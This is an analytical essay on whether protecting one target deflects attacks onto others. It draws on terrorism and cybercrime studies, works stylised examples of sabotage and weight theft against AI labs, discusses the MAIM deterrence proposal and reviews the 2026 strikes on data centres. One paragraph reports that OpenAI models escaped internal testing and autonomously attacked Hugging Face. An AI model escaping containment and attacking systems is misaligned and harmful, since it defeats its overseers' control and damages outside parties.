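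A harder problem is that the series count attacks, not attackers, so a fall in one kind of attack and a rise in another could involve entirely different people. Many hijackers in those years only wanted to get to Cuba and would have gained nothing from kidnapping an ambassador. Yet Bandyopadhyay and Sandler count a domestic American flight that an asylum seeker forces to Cuba as international terrorism.

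Dugan and colleagues tried to separate terrorist hijackings from others. They analysed 826 attempted hijackings from 1947 to 1985, 123 of which they could identify as terrorist, and estimated how each policy affected the time until the next attempt. After the measures of early 1973, the rate of non-terrorist hijackings fell by about 63 percent. The rate of terrorist hijackings fell by an estimated 47 percent or so, but this change was not statistically significant.

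Dugan and colleagues conclude that the policies affected ordinary hijackers but not terrorists. If that is right, much of the fall in skyjackings came from people who had no reason to take up kidnapping, and the rise in kidnappings needs another explanation. But the evidence for a difference is weak because there were so few terrorist cases. The true effect on terrorist hijackings could be anything from a fall of about three-quarters to a small rise, and the difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance.

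### Do the other studies agree?

Lum, Kennedy and Sherley (2006), in *The Effectiveness of Counter-Terrorism Strategies*, searched for all evaluations of counterterrorism measures. Out of more than 20,000 publications on terrorism, only seven met their standard. They pooled the results on airport security and found that, on average, hijackings fell by 6.3 per period and other attacks rose by 6.8. Taken together, the findings showed no significant change.

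These results are weaker confirmation than they seem, because most of the seven studies used versions of the same chronology of attacks, and Enders and Sandler wrote or co-wrote three of them. The pooling is also rough. Some studies counted attacks by the month and others by the quarter, and the same attack could appear under several headings, for example as a bombing and as an incident with deaths. The average change also differs from the change in the total number of attacks. If hijackings fell by 6 and two other kinds of attack rose by 6 each, the average change would be a rise of 2, but the total would rise by 6. Lum and colleagues call the pooled figures illustrative.

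The evidence is also old. According to CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department guide to what works against crime, four of the five airport studies used data from 1968 to 1988, and the fifth used data that ended in 1996. None of them covers the security that airports introduced after 2001.

### Embassies and the people who leave them

The United States fortified its embassies in October 1976 and again in October 1985. According to Sandler, attacks on American diplomatic targets fell from about eight a quarter before the first programme to just over three a quarter afterwards. Enders and Sandler found that in the long run fortification reduced barricade missions but increased assassinations. Diplomats and soldiers still had to leave the compound, and some attackers waited to strike them outside.

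GAO's *Overseas Security* (2005), a report by the US Congress's audit office, counted 32 embassy officials whom terrorists had attacked outside their embassies since 1968, of whom 23 died. That is less than one official a year, whereas the fall in attacks on diplomatic targets was almost 20 a year. The comparison is loose because the two counts use different definitions, but it suggests that most of the attacks that fortification prevented were not redirected at embassy officials elsewhere.

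Lum and colleagues concluded that fortifying embassies does not appear to reduce attacks on them. Their pooled estimate is a fall of 0.45 attacks per period, statistically indistinguishable from zero. But the average includes skyjackings, bombings and other attacks away from embassies. If fortification pushed attackers towards those targets, a large fall at embassies and a rise elsewhere would cancel out. An average near zero could therefore mean either that fortification had no effect or that it moved attacks elsewhere.

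Terrorists have also moved from people to buildings. According to *Accelerating Transformation*, a chapter of a State Department history, terrorists in the 1960s and early 1970s mostly kidnapped individual diplomats. After a crowd seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979, attackers turned to embassy buildings in Pakistan, Libya, Lebanon and Kuwait. By then the first fortification programme was more than two years old. The chapter attributes the change to the embassies' value as symbols of the United States, which fortification does not reduce.

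If embassy walls lead attackers to target American diplomats in the street instead, the United States still bears the loss, so this kind of deflection gives it no reason to overspend on walls. In Turkey in 2003, however, an attack seems to have moved to another country's building. START, a terrorism research centre at the University of Maryland, cites an al-Qaeda cell that gave up on the well-defended American embassy and chose a softer British consulate.

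### Deadlier substitutes and ways round the barrier

Bandyopadhyay and Sandler report that the kidnappings to which terrorists mainly switched in the 1970s caused more casualties than skyjackings. The increase in assassinations also suggests that the substitute attacks were deadlier, since most hijackers released their hostages. Society could therefore have been worse off even if only one such attack replaced each prevented skyjacking, and even without counting the cost of the metal detectors.

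Sandler also sees a possible gain from spending on protection for prominent sites such as monuments and government buildings. Even if the number of attacks stays the same, terrorists may move to places where fewer people would die and the symbolic damage would be smaller. Mikos makes the same argument about crime victims.

Hardening a target might also make attacks on it more violent, if attackers bring more force to overcome the protection. The criminologists Henda Hsu and David McDowall tested this using data from 1970 to 2001, as described in University at Albany's *Can Terror Prevention Strategies Backfire?* (2017). They found that attacks on aviation and on American diplomatic targets did not become deadlier as security improved. Their result does not contradict the finding on kidnappings, because it covers only the protected targets.

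Some attackers kept the same target but changed their tools. Hijackers began to carry plastic guns, which metal detectors do not detect. Others boarded flights on the American east coast with bottles of liquid that they said was flammable, and threatened to set themselves and the passengers alight unless the plane went to Cuba. American hijackings had dropped to 2 in 1973, by the count of Dugan and colleagues, but there were 20 in 1980 and 21 in 1983. Other hijackers learned from news reports which tricks had worked, so one person's discovery made the detectors less effective at every airport.

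The attack on Istanbul's Atatürk airport in June 2016 followed a similar course within a single day. Passengers had to pass through metal detectors to enter the terminal, which most American airports do not require. Turkish officials said that this screening turned the attackers away at first and that they came back with long-range weapons (Buchanan, Daniel and Pearce 2016, *Does More Security at Airports Make Us Safer*).

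When attackers change their methods, targets can have less reason to outspend each other on protection. If a detector will work for only five years, an airport gains less from buying one, whether the detector would reduce attacks overall or shift them to other targets.

### Cases in which little moved

Israel began building a barrier in and around the West Bank in 2002 to keep out suicide bombers. Perry, Apel and colleagues (2016) compared attacks from 1999 to 2011 with the dates each section went up. They found that the barrier, together with the security operations around it, prevented attacks and deaths with little if any apparent displacement. One likely reason is that the barrier protects a whole stretch of territory, so a bomber who cannot cross it cannot switch to another café there, as he could if only one café had a guard.

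A study summarized by START found no support for the common expectation that heavy security in the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001 would lead terrorists to strike Americans abroad instead. Security measures at home affected attacks on American targets both inside and outside the country, without shifting them from one to the other. Most foreign groups that attacked Americans had never depended on reaching the United States. Sandler reports no international terrorist incidents on American soil in 1998 or 2000 and only one in 1999, so border controls had few attacks to deflect.

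Terrorism within countries has grown much faster than terrorism across borders. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler count just over 3 domestic attacks for every international one from 1970 to 2000, and more than 12 from 2005 to 2020. Civil wars explain this better than tighter borders in rich countries, which could have led attackers who could not travel to strike at home. Bandyopadhyay and Sandler note that domestic terrorism rose after those borders were tightened, but Gleditsch, Polo and Ruggeri (2026), in *A transformation of political violence?*, find that the growth in terrorism came largely from rebels who were already fighting a civil war.

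Those rebels mostly kept fighting soldiers while they bombed civilians, because each kind of attack helped the other. The Tamil Tigers in Sri Lanka, for example, fought a conventional war in the north and sent suicide bombers to the capital, which forced the government to keep troops there. Economists call such activities complements. If a government makes one harder, the other may become less useful, and then protection in one place reduces attacks in another.

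Field data rarely show what attackers believed about their targets. *New study provides insights for counterterrorism management* (Richter, 2025) describes an experiment that measured those beliefs directly. Nearly 1,000 people played a pirate who could rob one of two beaches or stay away. A queen announced where she had put her defences, and the players knew she might be lying. They tended to attack the beach they thought was undefended. If they thought both were defended, they were more likely to stay away, even when the queen had deceived them. When they learned that she valued one beach more, they assumed she had defended it.

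The players risked a small payment rather than their lives, so the sizes of the effects mean little for terrorism. But the pattern fits Shavell's distinction between deflection and deterrence.

### When the attacker can hit everyone

A terrorist group has a limited number of people and weapons, so attacking one embassy leaves it with fewer for the next. Much cybercrime isn't limited in this way. A criminal who sends a million fraudulent emails spends almost nothing on the last one. He doesn't have to choose between two recipients, so if one has a good spam filter, the other gets the same email as before.

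In the ten-target example, the attacker compared the targets and picked one. A mass attacker asks of each target separately whether

chance of success × gain > cost of one more attempt

and attacks every target for which this is true. Nothing about the other targets appears in the condition. When the cost of an attempt is close to zero, almost everybody qualifies, and one person's protection neither harms nor helps the rest.

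Protection can help people who don't have it if the attacker has to pay for the campaign as a whole. Suppose a criminal pays $500 for software and a list of a million addresses, and ten recipients each lose $100 to him. He makes a profit of $500. If 60 percent of people had protection that stopped the fraud, he could expect only four victims and $400, which wouldn't cover his costs, so he would not start. Those four would keep their money because other people had bought protection. As with hidden protection, people are therefore likely to buy too little.

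But automation seldom covers the whole crime. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. A gang can search for weak networks automatically, but its members may have to bargain with each victim and launder the money themselves. Suppose a gang tries 10,000 similar companies a month and breaks into 2 percent of them, or 200. It can extort at most 200 victims, and fewer if its members don't have time to deal with them all.

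Suppose half of the companies buy protection that halves their chance of a break-in, so that the gang gets into 150. The table shows the result for a gang that can deal with 20 victims a month and for one that can deal with any number. The first gang picks its 20 at random from the companies it has entered.

| | Victims with protection | Victims without protection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Gang limited to 20, before** | 10 | 10 | 20 |
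| **Gang limited to 20, after** | 6.7 | 13.3 | 20 |
| **Unlimited gang, before** | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| **Unlimited gang, after** | 50 | 100 | 150 |

In the "before" rows, "with protection" means the companies that later buy it. Protection only moves the crime when the gang is limited, as barring one window did in the street of two houses, but it prevents 50 attacks and moves none when the gang is unlimited. These figures are invented, but they show that deflection in cybercrime depends on what the criminals are short of. If software also did the bargaining, protection would deflect fewer attacks, and there would be many more victims.

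Attackers' limited resources may force them to choose between organizations rather than between individual victims. In phishing, criminals copy a bank's website to collect customers' passwords. They can send the link to any number of people, so one customer's caution does not put another at greater risk. But they do have to decide which bank to copy. A bank that takes days to get a false site removed gives them longer to collect passwords than one that takes hours, so a bank that speeds up its removals gives them a reason to imitate a slower one. Banks may therefore race to remove false sites faster than one another.

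Stolen payment cards are scarce too, because the bank blocks a card once it notices the fraud. A thief therefore wants to use each one where it is most likely to work. The chip cards that British banks introduced in the 2000s were hard to copy for use in British shops. But thieves could still use the card numbers online, and they could use copied magnetic stripes in countries whose shops did not yet read chips. Both kinds of fraud grew after the change. Online shopping was also growing quickly and would have attracted thieves anyway, so not all of that growth was deflection.

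### What the attacker wants

Card thieves could easily switch from shops to websites because the money was just as good. The Mexican car thieves apparently wanted parts, so they needed another car of the same model. Terrorists who wanted ransoms or publicity could turn from skyjacking to kidnapping, but a hijacker who wanted passage to Cuba had no such alternative.

How many substitutes a target has depends on the attacker. A ransomware gang that cannot get into a hospital can try a law firm, since either may pay. A spy who wants one company's designs gains nothing by breaking into a less secure company, unless that company has a copy of the designs or a connection to the first company's network.

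## If a leading AI lab hardens, who is attacked instead?

Attackers may strike an AI lab for different reasons. A state may want to slow a rival country's AI development, a thief may want a copy of a model's weights (the trained parameters needed to run it), and an extortionist wants money. If the lab hardens, each will look for a different kind of substitute target.

### A saboteur and three labs

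Suppose a state's saboteur can carry out one attack, which costs 20 whether or not it succeeds. Disrupting lab A, the leader, would be worth 100 to him, lab B 60, and lab C, a small project, 10. His chance of success is 0.5 at A, 0.6 at B and 0.9 at C. He chooses the lab with the highest value of

chance of success × value − cost of the attack

and does nothing if no lab offers more than zero. The figures are invented, and the table shows what he expects to gain at each lab as A and B harden.

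| | Lab A | Lab B | Lab C | He attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **At first** | 30 | 16 | −11 | A |
| **A cuts his chance to 0.3** | 10 | 16 | −11 | B |
| **B also cuts his chance to 0.3** | 10 | −2 | −11 | A |
| **A cuts his chance again, to 0.15** | −5 | −2 | −11 | Nobody |

The saboteur switches to B when A adds its first measure, and back to A when B adds one. He gives up only when A adds a second. He never switches to C, the easiest target, because an attack costs 20 and even certain success there would bring him only 10.

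Suppose a lab loses as much from a successful attack as the saboteur gains. A's first measure then eliminates A's expected loss of 50 but creates an expected loss of 36 for B, so the labs' combined expected loss falls by only 14. The next table shows the same comparison for each measure.

| Measure | Saving to the lab that buys it | Saving to all the labs together |
|---|---|---|
| **A cuts his chance to 0.3** | 50 | 14 |
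| **B cuts his chance to 0.3** | 36 | 6 |
| **A cuts his chance again, to 0.15** | 30 | 30 |

If each measure costs 20, the labs buy all three. This keeps the saboteur away, but the labs spend 60 to avoid an expected loss of 50. If each measure cost 12, they would spend 36, and buying all three would be best for them as a group. The labs overinvest when each measure costs between about 17 and 25.

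A also has a reason to make its first measure visible, although the labs as a group would have a lower expected loss if it were hidden. If the saboteur doesn't know about the measure, he still attacks A, and the expected loss is 30. If he knows, he attacks B, where the expected loss is 36, but A bears none of it.

Small projects are in danger when the attacker doesn't care how advanced his victim is. If all three labs were worth 30 to him, he would expect to gain 7 by attacking C and to lose by attacking A or B, so he would start with C.

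### Why strong contestants attract sabotage

The example assumes that the leader is worth most to a saboteur. Economists have derived a similar result from models of contests, such as several employees competing for one promotion. Each employee can improve his chances by working harder or by hindering the others. Chen (2003) found in *Sabotage in Promotion Tournaments* that more able employees attract more attacks.

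*Selection Tournaments, Sabotage, and Participation* (Münster, 2006) studies contests between at least three people who know one another's abilities. A contestant's output is what his effort produces, minus what each rival destroys, plus luck, and the highest output wins. Münster proves that contestants with higher expected output attract at least as much sabotage from every rival as weaker ones do. In the simplest version of his model, sabotage can fully offset differences in ability, so that luck alone decides who wins. The ablest people may then prefer not to compete. He cites an experiment by Harbring and colleagues, with somewhat different rules, that supports the idea that abler contestants attract more sabotage.

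This is because a contestant gains nothing from beating one rival if it loses to another. Suppose a state's own lab has a 0.2 chance of finishing ahead of A and a 0.5 chance of finishing ahead of B. If these outcomes are independent, its chance of beating both is 0.10. Sabotaging either lab adds 0.2 to its chance of beating that lab. Sabotaging A therefore raises its chance of beating both to 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.20, while sabotaging B raises it only to 0.2 × 0.7, or 0.14.

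Now suppose A hardens, so that an attack there adds only 0.05 to the state's chance of beating A. Attacking A would raise the state's overall chance by 0.025 and attacking B would raise it by 0.04, so the state attacks B instead. But a saboteur with almost no hope of catching the leader gains little by attacking the second-placed lab. If the state's lab had only a 0.02 chance of beating A, attacking B would add 0.004.

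Münster also finds that "easy victims", whom the others can sabotage more easily, attract more sabotage. A lab with weak security resembles an easy victim, so hardening one lab should push some sabotage towards labs that are still easy to attack. His result about the strongest contestant depends on assuming that the damage done by one rival doesn't change how much damage another can do. Chen drops this assumption, and in his model the contestant with the highest expected output does not always attract the most sabotage.

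A contestant who sabotages one rival also helps his other rivals, who contribute nothing. In *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, Konrad (2000) concludes that sabotage is therefore mainly a problem when there are few contestants. If ten contestants have equal chances and one of them knocks out a rival, his chance rises from 10 percent to about 11 percent, and the eight others gain just as much. With three contestants, his chance would rise from 33 to 50 percent. Each lab therefore has a stronger motive for sabotage in an industry with two or three leading labs than in one with ten.

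In AI, these models fit an attacking state that has its own labs in the race. Other states may only want to delay when a rival country reaches some dangerous capability, and then that country's labs may not be substitute targets. Suppose lab A will reach the capability in 12 months and lab B in 14, and a successful attack delays either lab by 6 months. Attacking A alone delays the country by only 2 months, because B now gets there first. Attacking B alone doesn't delay the country, and attacking both delays it by 6 months. If A becomes impossible to attack, B is no longer worth attacking either, so A's protection makes B safer. The first example left this out by giving each lab a fixed value, as if slowing B were useful whatever happened to A.

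### Thieves and extortionists

A thief wants a powerful model and hardly cares who built it. Suppose A's weights are worth 100 to him and B's are worth 95, but he can download a model worth 50 for free. Stealing A's weights then gains him only 50 over the free model, and stealing B's gains him 45. If an attack costs 20 and has a 0.5 chance of success at either lab, he tries A first. A only needs to reduce his chance of success there to below 0.45 to make B the better target. The saboteur in the first example, given the same 0.5 chance at both labs, would switch to B only if his chance at A fell below 0.3.

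Labs with similar models are therefore more exposed to deflected theft than to deflected sabotage. A lab whose model is no better than the free one has nothing this thief wants, even if its security is weak.

Better free models reduce the incentive to steal from any lab. If the free model in the example were worth 62, theft would no longer be worthwhile at either lab. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, researchers think China's embrace of open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, is narrowing the gap with the United States. That should make some thieves less interested in American weights, though a state may still gain something from stealing the best closed models that it cannot get from free ones.

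A stolen model could also hurt people who have no stake in any lab. In the example, if A alone cuts the thief's chance to 0.3, he goes to B, where he still has a 0.5 chance of getting a model almost as powerful, so the public is hardly any safer. Theft is worth attempting unless both labs push his chance below 0.4. The level of spending that is best for the labs as a group doesn't account for harm to the public, so labs could spend more than that and still spend too little to protect everyone else.

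A state may also steal a model to keep up. Wildeford and Delaney wrote in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025) that China could very likely steal an American model if it wanted to, and that theft could keep it competitive even if its own industry fell behind. A state that can copy the leader has less reason to slow it down. If the leading lab blocks theft but not sabotage, the state may therefore sabotage that lab instead, which puts no other lab at risk.

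The extortionist cares how easily he can get in and how much the victim can pay. If each of the three labs in the first example could pay 50, he would expect to gain 25 from C, 10 from B and 5 from A. Once C cut his chance of getting in to 0.5, he would move from C, the least protected lab until then, to B. If C could pay only 10, he would ignore C, as the saboteur did.

Extortionists aren't limited to AI labs. When a lab hardens, most of the extortion it avoids probably shifts to companies that have nothing to do with AI, so other labs might see little increase in attacks.

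### Should labs stay open to sabotage?

Some researchers think the threat of sabotage could make AI development safer. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) defends a proposal about superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human abilities at nearly all mental tasks, that Dan Hendrycks published earlier that year with Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang. A state that alone controlled such a system might dominate every other state, so its rivals would be likely to sabotage the project before it succeeded, starting with covert interference and destroying data centres if necessary. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction in nuclear strategy.

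The hope is that states that expect sabotage will avoid the most dangerous projects, so little sabotage will happen. The main activity to deter is AI research in which AI systems design their own successors without humans. Under the proposal, states would explain in advance what would provoke them and how they would escalate. They would also build data centres far from cities and let rivals see what they are doing.

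Under MAIM, by contrast, a hardened lab may harm other countries even if it deflects no attacks to them, because they can no longer stop it. Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden AI development in ways that others could see as a drastic escalation. If a state hardens anyway and refuses to negotiate, they would take that as confirmation of its hostile intentions. They also see some use in the cost of hardening, because paying for protection leaves a state less money for research, which would help to slow the race. The labs in the first example would count the money spent on protection as wasted.

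A state that fears losing its chance may also attack before the hardening is finished. In the first example, suppose A announces that it will soon cut the saboteur's chance from 0.5 straight to 0.15. If he waits, attacking A will no longer be worthwhile. If he strikes at once, he gains from any attack that costs less than 50, so he might use a riskier or more violent method than he otherwise would. Hendrycks and Khoja warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their best models. The attack would still hit the same country but do far more damage.

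Critics doubt that states could keep such a threat credible. Wildeford and Delaney list several differences from nuclear deterrence:

- A missile launch is unmistakable, whereas AI improves by small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack.
- States may not be able to see a rival's progress or judge how dangerous it is.
- The victim may rebuild a damaged data centre or move the work to another one.
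- The victim may answer sabotage with force, which could deter the saboteur instead.

They describe an alternative in which the United States would threaten massive retaliation, harden its labs and hide their progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without firm agreements about red lines and escalation.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM does not depend on retaliation, since its purpose is to disrupt the dangerous project itself. They also don't think every red line has to be precise. American generals have left it vague which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and Hendrycks and Khoja argue that the threat has worked anyway. They reply that any race to superintelligence would create a risk of attacks based on bad intelligence, with or without MAIM. *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, published in AI Frontiers, argues that the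 proposal underestimates how hard it is to observe a rival's work. This also matters for deflection, because a state that cannot tell which lab leads cannot reliably target the leader or the closest second.

Another objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja attribute to Rehman and colleagues at the research institute RAND, is that a threat of sabotage may not persuade a state to stop its project. If the state carries on and is sabotaged, it loses only the project, which it would also have lost by stopping. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat could still steer a determined state towards less dangerous methods.

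They also argue that the largest data centres are too big and give off too much heat to go underground easily. But the UAE's interest in underground sites suggests that the physical vulnerability MAIM relies on may not last.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), Barnett and Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, point out that a balance based on sabotage needs moderate security. The main projects would have to keep out terrorists and other non-state thieves, but still let rival states watch them and interfere. Barnett and Scher also ask whether sabotage could work repeatedly, since each attack may use up a method and each side will strengthen its defences, until perhaps no method is left. They raise the idea of an agreement not to put data centres in bunkers or submarines. Such an agreement would probably be hard to keep.

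### How well protected are the labs in 2026?

OpenAI and Anthropic, the two best-known labs, may be close to the middling level that Barnett and Scher describe. RAND's five-level scale rates how well a developer protects its model weights. At level 3, a lab can keep out criminal groups but cannot reliably stop skilled government hackers. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), the *Financial Times* reported on 4 December 2026 that both labs were at or just below level 3.

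Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems. But Faisal also cites an August risk report in which Anthropic said its security for its more capable models was not good enough. Anthropic said its safeguards could not handle sophisticated insiders or states using previously unknown software flaws, and added that no leading developer met that standard.

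If these ratings are right, deflection in 2026 should mostly involve criminals. An extortion gang that cannot get into OpenAI or Anthropic will look elsewhere, while government hackers don't yet need to. This would change if one company reached level 4 or 5 and the other stayed behind, because a state that wanted either company's weights would then have a clear reason to target the weaker lab.

The ratings are too coarse to show which lab is weaker today. Two labs at the same level can still differ enough to matter to an attacker who compares them closely, and Faisal gives no ratings for Google, Meta, xAI or the Chinese developers. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organization FAR.AI, found large differences between four developers' models, but it tested safeguards against misuse by customers, which don't stop a thief from copying the weights.

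Published security ratings can make deflection more likely because they make hidden protection visible, as a window sticker announcing a safe does. Customers and governments can use the ratings to decide which labs to trust, but attackers can also use them to find less protected labs.

The reports also do not suggest that labs have been trying to outspend one another on security. Anne Neuberger, a former American deputy national security adviser, told the *Financial Times* that the labs' spending on security does not match what they say about the risks. She thinks they could do much more and that governments should require it. Her criticism would make sense even if hardening deflected attacks, because labs deciding alone have little reason to count the harm a stolen model could do to the public.

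### Ways in through other companies

No study measures deflection between AI labs. The security reviews rate protection but do not count attacks, and labs have little reason to announce that they turned an attacker away. Reports of breaches at smaller firms and suppliers don't show deflection either, because most companies have weak points and could have been breached even if no lab were better protected.

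In July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and tools, detected an autonomous cyberattack on its systems. A few days later, OpenAI revealed that its own models, which had escaped internal testing, had carried it out (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #78*). The case shows a weak point at a company that many AI developers use. It doesn't show deflection, since the attack began inside a leading lab, and no attacker had tried such a lab, failed and chosen Hugging Face instead.

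A breach at a supplier would be better evidence of deflection if investigators could show that the attackers had tried the lab first. A rise in attacks on the labs' suppliers after the labs hardened would also suggest deflection, if attacks on similar companies that don't supply labs did not rise too. The Lockerbie bomb reached Pan Am through another airline, but that alone does not prove that Pan Am's checks had turned the bombers away.

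The consequences of an attack through a supplier depend on how many labs use it. In the first example, after both labs have hardened, the saboteur has only a 0.15 chance of success if he attacks A directly. Suppose he could instead reach A by breaking into one of its suppliers, with an overall chance of 0.3. He would gain 10 from that attack, so he would make it. A's expected loss would be 30 again, and its second measure would have achieved nothing. If A could halve the saboteur's chance at the supplier for 20, the attack would no longer be worthwhile, and A would have good reason to spend the money.

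Suppose that B uses the same supplier, and one break-in there would damage both labs. The saboteur would expect to gain 28 from it, almost as much as he could have gained from A before anyone hardened. Halving his chance of success would no longer stop him, but it would save A 15 and B 9. Neither lab would pay the full 20 for that, although together they would save 24. The labs could therefore spend too much on pushing the saboteur towards each other and too little on protecting the supplier they share.

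## Have the 2026 strikes on data centres been deflected between countries?

Rival labs may also share a data centre, and the host country is mostly responsible for defending it against drones and missiles. In 2026 three states attacked data centres from the air. Iran struck Amazon's sites in the Gulf, and Russia and Ukraine struck each other's.

### From the Gulf to Russia

Before sunrise on 1 March, Iranian Shahed drones hit two Amazon data centres in the UAE. Debris from a nearby strike damaged a third in Bahrain, according to *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI. By mid-March Iran was threatening American technology companies generally. Semafor's *Iran targets Gulf’s tech infrastructure* (2026) lists Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia, Oracle and Palantir. On 3 April Iran's Revolutionary Guards threatened Stargate UAE,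 a $30 billion AI data centre under construction in Abu Dhabi, according to Small Wars Journal's *Iran’s Stargate Threat* (2026).

Amazon's sites in Bahrain remained a target. *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (Tangermann, 2026) reports another drone strike there in April. The Guards said on 21 July that they had targeted Amazon's Bahrain sites again, according to The New Arab's *Gulf data centres targeted by Iran* (2026). On 15 September Amazon announced that it had permanently lost the customer data in all its Bahraini zones (clusters of one or more data centres) and in one of its three zones in the UAE. In October Iranian officials warned that US-linked data centres and AI facilities could be next if the war resumed. They also had plans to cut internet cables under the Gulf, according to The Straits Times' *Iran has detailed plans to hit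 Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026).

Russia turned to Ukrainian data centres in mid-September. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Kyiv internet providers report major outages after Russian attacks damage data centers* that about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv had internet problems after a drone attack on 23 September. On 25 September Russian forces damaged a Datagroup data centre, but the company kept its services running from backup sites. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) reports that a strike the next day shut down a Cosmonova data centre and interrupted several television channels. Ukraine's prime minister said the attacks had damaged about ten data centres in Kyiv that month, according to Первак's Ukrainian-language report, *У Києві у вересні через атаки РФ були пошкоджені близько 10 дата-центрів*.

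Ukraine struck back in October with drone attacks on five Russian data centres. Three belonged to Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, and were hit at Sasovo on 8 October, Kaluga on the 9th and Vladimir on the 11th. The others were one belonging to Sberbank, the country's biggest bank, hit at Balakovo on the 14th, and one serving the social network VKontakte, hit in St Petersburg on the 18th. These dates come from Fortune's *'This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race'* (2026), an Associated Press report. The sites held about 11 percent of Russia's data centre capacity, and full repairs could take up to six months, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia’s AI Ambitions Take a Hit With Ukrainian Data Center Strikes* (2026). News reports up to early December do not seem to mention a later strike on a data centre in any of these countries.

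### Which attackers could choose between countries?

A strike can be deflected from one country to another only if the same attacker is willing to hit either. Iran met this condition, since it fired at several Gulf states that host American forces. Russia and Ukraine were each fighting one enemy, so better air defence in Kyiv would not have sent a Russian drone to Bahrain. Deflection therefore does not explain why the strikes came first in the Gulf, then in Ukraine and then in Russia. At most, Iran's strikes spread the idea by showing how vulnerable data centres are.

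If protection deflects attacks, they should fall in one country and rise in another. Retaliation should raise them in both, and attacks did rise in both countries in September and October. Benson (2026), in *Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained*, reports that Kyiv says it struck Yandex in retaliation for Russian strikes on similar targets. Benson adds that Ukraine had for months been attacking infrastructure that Russia's largest businesses depend on, so data centres may have been the next step in that campaign anyway.

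Russia's defence ministry said it struck the data centres of Omega Telecom and Kyivstar because they provided internet to Ukraine's armed forces, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thinks that Russia was looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine after battlefield setbacks, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026). If so, Ukraine's defence at the front may have pushed some attacks onto its cities. But Ukraine bears the loss in both places, so this deflection gives it no reason to overspend, as with the American embassies.

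Ukraine also differed from the saboteur who targets the leading lab, because it attacked Russian data centres as part of its war with Russia. Sberbank estimates that Russian developers are up to nine months behind the United States and China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* reports that a Kremlin-aligned university puts the gap at three to five years, and predicts that the strikes will have little effect on the global AI race. Leaving American labs' data centres unguarded would not have drawn any of these drones to them.

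### Did defended bases push Iranian fire onto civilian sites?

That leaves the Gulf, where attacks could have moved between countries or from military bases to civilian sites. No military analyst seems to have tested whether they did, but there are arguments on both sides.

Data centres are easy to damage. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says they are large and surrounded by exposed cooling units, generators and turbines. According to the Associated Press, a drone with a fairly light load of explosives can do lasting damage. If a base has interceptors and a data centre has none, a commander with a limited number of drones can expect each drone to do more damage if sent to the data centre.

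Air defence can also shift damage without changing what the attacker aims at. ORF Middle East's *The GCC Data Centre Industry* notes that falling debris from interceptions damaged energy and industrial sites in the region. When a defender shoots down a drone heading for a base, the people who live or work underneath may bear the loss instead. RUSI attributes the damage to a data centre in Bahrain on 1 March to a nearby strike and does not mention an interception. In either case, Iran may not have been aiming at the data centre.

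Most published explanations of the strikes concern what Iran wanted. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, said that Iran was trying to raise the cost of the war for the United States and the Gulf states. He called the technology industry "the symbolic heart of US-Gulf cooperation" (The Express Tribune, 2026). Soliman (2026), in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*, also thinks the strikes were deliberate and meant to create doubts about building AI infrastructure in the UAE. ORF Middle East says that Iran's side saw the data centres as extensions of American or Israeli military infrastructure. On any of these accounts, Iran would have had a reason to hit data centres even if every military base had been undefended.

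Iran did not give up on bases either. Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops outside Abu Dhabi, has been a target in the war, according to The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). The timing also weakens the deflection argument, because Iran hit the data centres the day after the United States and Israel opened the war, when it had hardly had time to try the bases and fail. But it may already have known how well defended the bases were.

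Both explanations could be true. Iran's aims could have led it to consider several kinds of target, and air defences could have determined which of these it struck. Measuring the effect of the defences would require knowing how many drones and missiles Iran aimed at each kind of site, and how those numbers changed when a site's defences did. The damage to three data centres in two countries on the morning of 1 March doesn't provide that information. All three belonged to Amazon, although Microsoft, Google and Oracle also have data centres in the region. Weak protection could explain this, but so could Amazon's prominence or chance.

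### Why did Ukraine hit those Russian sites?

Ukraine could choose between sites inside Russia. Three of Yandex's six major data centres escaped, two near Moscow and one in the Vladimir region, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis*. Stronger air defences around the capital might explain why the two near Moscow were spared, but distance doesn't, because Vladimir is farther from Ukraine.

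But the three sites that Ukraine hit were also more valuable. They housed all of Yandex's working supercomputers, according to *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report published by KSL. Kaluga was the company's largest data centre, with a design capacity of 63 megawatts, according to Fire Point, which made the drones that struck it. The third site that escaped was in a region where Ukrainian drones had already got through.

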